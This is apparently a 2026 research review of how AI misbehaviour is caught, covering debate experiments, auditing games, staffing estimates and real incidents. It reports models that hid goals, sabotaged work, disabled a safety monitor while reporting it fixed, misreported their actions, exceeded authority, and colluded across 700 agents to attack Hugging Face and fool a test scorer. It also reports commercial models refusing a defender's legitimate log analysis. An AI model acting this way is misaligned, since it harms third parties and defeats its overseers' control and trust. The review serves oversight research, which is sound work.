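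In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people without using a hidden text. They asked 507 non-experts to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person then either read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy (consultancy), and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, to 48.8%.

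This is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't much better than guessing. The people in the debate group also started below 50%, partly because the study deliberately included many people with false beliefs. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their score would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

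Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when judges voted as a group and more confident votes counted for more. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, minorities that were right gave up their answer more often than minorities that were wrong switched to the right one. The effect reversed in diverse panels, which fits the argument that extra reviewers add little when they share an assumption.

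Developers would like AI judges to take over some of this work, but the results are mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also mention one study in which training models through debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

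Debate hasn't yet been shown to help human judges more than hearing a model argue for the answer it favours, which is the comparison that matters most in practice. Models in ordinary use argue this way, and the answer they favour is usually right, whereas the single adviser in these experiments argues for a wrong answer half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method helped human judges more than hearing a modern model argue for its own preferred answer. Carro and colleagues also assigned the answers, so their experiment didn't make this comparison.

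It is also unclear how well debate will work as models improve. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games and found that debate did best, but that every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues describe the debate results more favourably because judges did about as well against stronger debaters, though they note that the questions stayed equally difficult.

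### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the judge chose from two or more given answers. An auditor looking for a hidden aim in a model instead has to work out what the aim might be, and the model may not have one.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing experiment in which one team trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and keep that objective secret. Four other teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

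This was good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden aim in a model trained to conceal it, at least when they know they are looking for one. It was much weaker evidence about why they succeeded, because each of the four teams played only once and couldn't play again after learning the answer. The losing team might have had less skill, poorer tools or less access to the model, or it might have been unlucky.

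Anthropic avoided the problem of repetition by having AI agents play the same game many times. Its July 2025 paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, look at its internal activity and search its training data. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often became fixed on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

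The agents' success depended heavily on the tools for examining the model's internals and on a semantic search tool, which finds training documents by their meaning rather than their exact words. This is the clearest evidence of what access contributed in the game. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not apply equally to people, because the agents sometimes struggled in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so they may score below 42% on an unfamiliar model.

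The human teams very probably did better than a single agent, but they may not have done better than the pooled agents. If each of the four teams had a single agent's 13% chance of winning, they would have won three or more games less than 1% of the time. With the pooled agents' 42% chance, they would have done so about 20% of the time.

Pooling seems to have worked less well than it could have. If four agents each had a 13% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one would succeed in about 43% of attempts. If Anthropic pooled more than four, either the agents tended to miss the same things or the agent that combined their findings sometimes failed to recognise the right answer.

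Anthropic built two other agents for narrower jobs. The agent with the best results was told by a researcher which behaviour to look for and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could tell models with that behaviour from models without it. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts.

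### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single hidden objective is a narrow test of an auditor, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one model is secretly loyal to Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. All 56 models had training that made them less likely to admit their hidden behaviour.

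The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. This standard is generous, because a developer would have to rule out the nine wrong guesses.

With only an ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. In each of them, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, tried them on the target and returned the answers. When the agent had to use the same three techniques without the second model, it did no better than with chat alone, and it often ignored one of the techniques completely.

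Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target then tended to report faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these, and its success rate fell to 22%. Summaries from Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic also uses to score fixes, lowered the agent's success rate slightly, to 31%, because it relied on them too much and asked fewer questions of its own. One set of summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. More information didn't guarantee better judgement, as was also true of the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers.

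Auditing success depended at least as much on how the target model had acquired its behaviour as on the tools. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 51%. On the hardest group it was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real misaligned model would resemble.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical decisions. Auditing agents found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When they could only question the model, their success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A high success rate may therefore reflect how much the models revealed about themselves rather than the auditor's skill.

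Results from planted faults may not apply to faults that arise by themselves, a doubt that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises about auditing games in general. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short, narrow course of extra training, which may leave traces that make the behaviour easier for an auditor to find than one that developed gradually.

### One expert and 2,100 transcripts

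In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They prepared five models, including three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions, along with scores and a summary report. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

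Bowman got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually detected sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

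The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the automated auditor, because the two innocent models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues say the auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But both the auditor and Bowman would have found it harder to catch saboteurs that tried to hide.

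### Skill, tools or access?

An audit may succeed because the auditor is skilled, has good tools, or can see things an ordinary user can't, such as the model's internals and training data. Developers need to know which matters most, since they can copy tools and grant access much faster than they can train people.

The studies are most informative about tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the same agent the same models and changed only the tool, over many runs, so differences in success can't be due to a better auditor. Their result also shows that tools and skill are hard to separate. The best tools used techniques that the agent already had in a simpler form, and added a good way of using those techniques. Someone who knew how to audit models had built that knowledge into the tool, as the designer of the rubber wheel did for pilots. But the researchers improved their tools by trying them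 on models whose faults they knew, and the tools stopped helping on the hardest models.

The evidence is mixed on whether auditors need access to a model's internals and training data. Anthropic's agents needed both to win the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. In their own benchmark, though, tools that used the internals did slightly better than chat on the easiest models (an average success rate of 47% against 40%) and slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, likewise reports that current tools such as activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, don't clearly help auditing agents. Access to the internals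 may be of little use until someone finds a better way to use it. The benchmark didn't include a tool for searching training data, so it can't show whether that access would have helped more.

Much less is known about how much the human auditor's skill matters. Anthropic notes that human auditors vary in ability and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful test. The sabotage experiment comes closest to testing this, because Bowman and the automated auditor worked from the same transcripts, and adding him raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three. But he was only one person and had years of relevant experience, so the result doesn't show whether someone less experienced would have helped as much.

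A careful reader without that experience might have caught the saboteurs too. In one transcript, the model's reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic", which takes no training to understand. In another, a model asked to repair a safety monitor stopped it from detecting anything and reported that it was fixed. A programmer would probably notice this, but someone who couldn't read code might believe the report. Expertise may have helped Bowman choose which scores to follow up with only two hours to work, and avoid mistaking the two innocent models for saboteurs because of their milder faults. None of these auditing studies gave novices and specialists the same tools and access, so they don't show how much of Bowman's success someone else could have matched.

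## Who found and corrected misaligned behaviour in real systems?

When a real system goes wrong, its developer often doesn't know what to look for, or even that anything is wrong, whereas Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs. OpenAI has described several such failures in enough detail to trace who noticed what and when.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it far more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

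OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the update had passed. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them. Experienced model designers at OpenAI also talked to the new version, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks".

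The automated tests and the A/B test looked good, but some designers felt the model was slightly off. They didn't identify the fault as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that users seemed to like, and it went ahead with the release.

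The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was obvious from user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring an old model did not require understanding the fault, and working out the cause took longer. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it explained more fully that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

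Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the designers, and OpenAI agreed that launching was the wrong call. But the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that a developer has hundreds of signals to check before a release, and notes that relying on a tester's sense that a model is odd feels risky.

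It would help to know how often OpenAI's designers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers have doubts about 90% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update they have doubts about would then have a 25% chance of being faulty. Most of their doubts would be false alarms, but that chance would still justify another week of testing for a product with 500 million weekly users.

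*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a LessWrong post, partly attributes the failure to OpenAI not running the right tests, which makes the designers seem less essential. Researchers had been working on sycophancy since at least 2023, and a benchmark of a few hundred conversations might have measured a problem that people had only vaguely sensed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process, so catching the same fault again should take less intuition.

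It also decided to give hands-on testing more weight, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and let some volunteers try updates early. Those changes help more with faults that nobody has thought to test for. The designers' impressions were valuable in April 2025 because there was no test for the fault.

The people who finally forced a response were mostly ordinary users, who needed no training to recognise absurd praise. But ordinary users had also liked the update in the A/B test. Perhaps people are more likely to enjoy a flattering answer to their own question than to approve of one that a stranger has posted.

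### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately from one another. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the company had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

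After another automated alert on 5 July, responders this time discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, repaired it over two days and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

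Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. Its staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. A company without the staff or hardware to do this might have had to read the logs by hand. Refusing legitimate requests is also a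 fault, and agents kept introducing it when they tried to make a model safer in Anthropic's week-long experiment.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged separate activity by agents inside its own systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack.

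OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and began containing the damage. By 23 July, it had shut down work involving that family of research models, except for one version that it didn't find until 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since the internal team saw the message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The automated tools worked fairly well, raising alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but people had to interpret the first two and treated them as security problems to patch. Someone who had studied how AI agents collude might have reacted differently to the message board. But some staff had already seen agents using one in May, so part of the problem was that information didn't reach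 the people making the decisions. Hiring more alignment specialists wouldn't have helped unless somebody had shown them the alerts.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist worked at the company for six days and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

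They also changed the explanation of why it happened. In July, Fortune had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, which may have been true of 30–40% of the programs in the test. Within hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

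To prevent a repeat, a developer needs to know what the agents were looking for. Hiding the answers better can help if agents are stealing them, but it won't stop agents from attacking other systems to find out how to deceive a scorer.

The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for three people to read. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use, and tried to check the important findings themselves.

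The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most. They also made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues admit they had to defer to these analysts a good deal. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI.

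GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The records weren't fully reliable either, because agents in at least 96 transcripts had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

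Time and access mattered as well as skill. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI, but the same three people returned twice, with more data, and substantially revised their report both times. Had they stopped after two days, the same experts would have produced a less reliable report.

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and agreed the questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its remedies would work. The investigators could therefore help explain what the agents did, but could not test the correction. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training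 data.

### Did OpenAI correct the behaviour?

OpenAI said the behaviour arose because the agents had impossible tasks, persisted for a very long time and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their original goal. The company promised tighter network controls, more monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents.

OpenAI also found that it already had tools that might have prevented the attack. The agents in the test were running without the standing instructions and automated reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran the reviewing system on some of the transcripts, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI ran these checks knowing what had gone wrong, so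 the results probably overstate how well the tools would have worked. Still, an automated reviewer would probably have flagged the agents' behaviour well before 20 July.

OpenAI built a test to see whether newer models had improved. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its authority. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without extra safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, never did. OpenAI's documentation says GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

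Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a less reassuring result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results could be right, but a developer that relied on the fall from 48% to zero would have thought the problem solved. A separate team of specialists revealed the disagreement by designing a different test.

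On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An automated monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This was much faster than the eight weeks it took before. It suggests that OpenAI had become better at catching this kind of behaviour than at preventing it, at least in its research models.

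### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

A week later, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

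Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It was better than its predecessor in other ways, and was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This persistence may be part of the same problem, since a model that works harder to get past obstacles may also treat a limit on its authority as an obstacle.

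Press reports attribute the decision to OpenAI but don't name the person who made it or explain how much of the testing was automated. Somebody still had to decide how much deception was too much. That decision was probably easier than the one about GPT-4o, because the tests showed the fault and nobody had to weigh a feeling that something was wrong against a good score.

OpenAI said it would investigate what caused the regression. By November 2026, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better professional work at lower cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and was the company's first public model to reach "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its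 filters for dangerous requests.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI found the cause of the earlier regression, or how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests. The company may have corrected the behaviour or decided that monitoring made the remaining risk acceptable. Only a correction would make the model itself more trustworthy, which developers need if they want it to help align its successors.

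### How much can these cases show?

The table compares how each problem came to light and what happened next.

| Case | First known warning | Explanation of the cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers, before launch | OpenAI, provisionally, about a week after launch | New instructions after three days, followed by a return to the old version |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | An internal team, around 26 May | OpenAI, METR and Redwood, by late August | Tests stopped around 20 July |
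| Research model reaching a chatbot, September 2026 | Automated monitor, after 15 minutes | A gap in network restrictions; the model's reasons are less clear | Run stopped about two and a half hours later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests, before launch | Still unknown when OpenAI cancelled the release | Release cancelled |

All of these cases come from one company, and most of the details come from its own accounts. The four cases are also a small part of what has gone wrong. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

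The cases that become public aren't typical. Faults that nobody notices go unreported, and so may faults that an automated test catches and a routine change to the training data removes. The public record therefore overrepresents failures serious enough to involve many people, and probably makes human investigation look more common than it is. Companies may also be less willing to discuss a release they should have cancelled than one they did cancel.

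Even these cases might have been handled with less expertise. A standard sycophancy test might have stopped the GPT-4o update. A rule to stop any test that triggers an unexplained security alert would have ended the hacking test on 27 June, although it would also have interrupted many harmless tests. Somebody would have had to write the sycophancy test and the rule beforehand, but junior staff or software could then have applied them.

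OpenAI would probably have found the outside investigators harder to replace. The investigators had to infer the aims of hundreds of agents from records that some of those agents had altered, with help from AI analysts they had reason to distrust. People without their experience might have accepted more of the analysts' mistakes. But Wijk and colleagues also missed some of those mistakes for a while, and no team with less experience examined the same transcripts, so nobody knows how much worse such a team would have done.

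## How many specialists does the work need, and will there be enough?

OpenAI found three experienced investigators for the Hugging Face incident, and even they had to leave most of the reading to AI. If every serious incident, new model and automated research programme needs people like them, developers could run out of human specialist capacity, which is the number of qualified people available for a task multiplied by the hours they can give it.

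### Counting the field

Transformer's figure of about 600 researchers in 2025 agrees with a public spreadsheet from that year. The spreadsheet lists 67 active organisations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff in technical AI safety, a somewhat wider field than alignment research. About 500 more people worked in policy, governance and other non-technical jobs.

The compiler looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess. Readers soon found that one organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, not the 30 listed. Another noticed that the compiler had revised the figures for earlier years upwards, and asked whether the current total might also be 50–100% too low. Part of that revision came from a change of method, so it isn't strong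 evidence of an undercount, but the total could easily be wrong by a few hundred.

The growth rate is also uncertain. An increase from 100 people in 2018 to 600 in 2025 is about 29% a year, while the curve the compiler fitted to the spreadsheet gives 21%. The spreadsheet assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, which overstates early staff numbers and makes growth look slower than it was. Projecting forward at these two rates gives roughly 730 to 780 people in 2026.

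Many more people want to join the field. Fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research will probably produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, three or four times the number of researchers counted in 2025. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work on AI safety. If every fellowship had the same rate, the field would roughly quadruple in a year. More likely, many fellows don't find jobs in the field, some attend more than one fellowship, or the 2025 count was much too low.

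Organisations that hire researchers say they can find promising beginners but not enough senior researchers to supervise them, so they favour applicants who can already work alone. The 600 therefore include people who still need supervision. Far fewer could lead an investigation like the one at OpenAI or judge whether a new model is safe, and nobody seems to have counted them.

### How much does automation save?

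Whether a few hundred people are enough depends on how much of the work they have to do themselves. Suppose people must do a share *h* of a project, measured by the time it used to take, and agents do the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If agents work 50 times faster than people, but people must still do 10% of the work, the project takes 0.10 + 0.90/50 = 0.118 times as long as before, so it goes about 8.5 times faster. The table gives other cases.

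| Share people must do | Speed-up if agents are 50 times faster | Speed-up if agents take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 2% | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 1,000 |

When people do half the work, faster agents make almost no difference. Cutting the human share from 10% to 2% triples the speed even if the agents don't improve. The last row shows the case Leike hopes for, in which 99.9% of the tasks are automated. The work then gets a thousand times faster only if the agents' part takes practically no time.

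The formula leaves out work that exists only because of automation, such as checking what the agents did. A specialist who does all the work herself doesn't need this check, because she knows what she did. Suppose a project used to take her 1,000 hours, and she must still do 20 of those hours herself. If agents finish the other 980 hours' worth in 19.6 hours, the project takes about 40 hours, a speed-up of 25. If she also has to spend 60 hours checking their work, it takes about 100 hours and the speed-up falls to 10.

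She doesn't have to sit and wait while the agents work, so the number of specialists a developer needs depends on the human hours per project rather than the total time:

specialists needed = projects per year × human hours per project ÷ hours per specialist per year

Suppose a specialist works 1,600 hours a year. Fifty specialists who did everything themselves could finish 80 of these projects a year. If each project needed only 80 hours of their time, the original 20 plus 60 for checking, the same fifty could finish 1,000. But if agents were cheap enough for the developer to start 10,000 projects a year, the developer would need 500 specialists, ten times as many as before automation.

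Nobody has measured what share of alignment research humans do, and it surely varies a lot between tasks. Humans did a small share of the work while Anthropic's agents searched for a better way to reduce sycophancy, and a larger share if one counts choosing the benchmarks and reading the results.

### More output, more review

Software companies have already had to deal with large amounts of AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main code.

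The company didn't reach its goal until the tenth month. By then, its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The company coped mostly by automating code review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

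People reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests but a larger number of them. If the company produced 310 pull requests for every 100 it had produced before, the number people reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. The number nobody looked at also rose, from about 11 to 99. Automation therefore raised the demand for reviewers even though the company was trying to get by with less review.

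Developers didn't have to undo merged changes at a higher rate, and AI-written changes weren't especially likely to be followed by bug fixes from the same author. These measures miss security holes, code that is hard to maintain and faults that take more than a few weeks to appear, so he and his colleagues are cautious about concluding that the company had been doing too much human review before. A company that sells customer-support software can accept this risk more easily than a developer deciding whether a model has hidden aims, because customers will complain if the software breaks and the company can then fix it.

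The company could increase its pool of reviewers by half in little more than a year because it already employed hundreds of other engineers who knew how to read code. An alignment team may not have a similar group to draw on. A developer that needed 50% more people who could assess a safety case would probably have to hire them from other developers, which would not increase the total number of specialists.

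By a rough calculation, checking the work of AI agents could take up most of the existing specialists' time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work in August 2026. If 6% of them worked on safety, in line with safety's share of the company's research computing in one week of July, that would be 1,800 agents. If each produced one result a day that took a person ten minutes to check, the checking would take 300 hours a day, or about 38 people working full time. If a proper check took two hours, it would take 450 people, or three-quarters of the field in 2025. How long each check takes matters far more here than the exact number of agents.

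Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same problem across the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They think this explains why chatbots and short pieces of code caught on first, since users could check those in seconds.

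This is a theory, not a measurement, and it may underestimate how much easier better tools can make checking. Lean has already made it easy to check the steps of some very difficult proofs. But the model includes an incentive that a count of the specialists needed would leave out. A company that can't afford to check its agents' work may find it profitable to use the work anyway, because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. A shortage of reviewers might therefore lead to unreviewed work, as it did at the software company, without ever causing unfilled jobs or rising salaries.

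Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. This would be a reason to keep human review of some results, though not necessarily all. A developer could have people check a random 2% of results in depth and use the error rate to decide how far to trust the automated reviewer on the rest. With 1,800 results a day and two hours for each check, that would need about nine people. This would work for common errors that a careful person can recognise, but it would be much less useful against a single disastrous error, which a 2% sample would miss 98% of the time.

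### An easy problem or a hard one

The number of specialists needed also depends on how much alignment research remains, which researchers disagree about more than any other factor. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough.

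His main reason is that developers can fail many times and learn from it. One failure would be fatal only if a new model gained a decisive advantage over everyone else before anyone could respond. He thinks that won't happen, because new models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only a little better than earlier models. He is also reassured by how well models learn to understand human values from human text.

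Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that repeated attempts help, and has promoted model organisms partly for that reason. But he thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. If so, experience with current models may be a poor guide to how much work is left. Garriga-Alonso's argument is persuasive about faults people notice, but less so about faults a model hides.

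The two views imply very different numbers of specialists. If the remaining research would take 2,000 years of one person's work without AI, and people must do 2% of it, 600 specialists could finish their 40 years of work in less than a month. If it would take 20,000 years and people must do 20% of it, the same 600 specialists would need nearly seven years to finish their 4,000 years of work. These figures are invented, but neither scenario seems absurd, and the second requires a hundred times as much human work as the first. Harder problems require more human work both because there is more research to do and because agents can do a smaller share of it by raising a score.

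Past projects don't show which is closer to the truth. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone. The kind of specialist needed also depends on who is right. If Garriga-Alonso is right, developers mostly need people who can apply known methods well, notice new faults and build tests for them, and many good engineers could learn to do that. If Hubinger is right, developers also need people who can find out which of today's assumptions will fail, and hiring more engineers won't meet that need.

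Several researchers have become more optimistic without concluding that the work can stop. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A 5% chance of extinction would still justify far more than 600 people if they could reduce it. Greenblatt thinks they could. In writings that Transformer cites, he calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" and estimates that it could fall to about 7% with international cooperation and heavy investment in safety. Hiring specialists who turn out to be unnecessary would also be a much smaller mistake than finding out too late that they were needed.

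### Who will check the developers?

Developers have recently created a new role for specialists by letting outsiders work inside their companies. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained.

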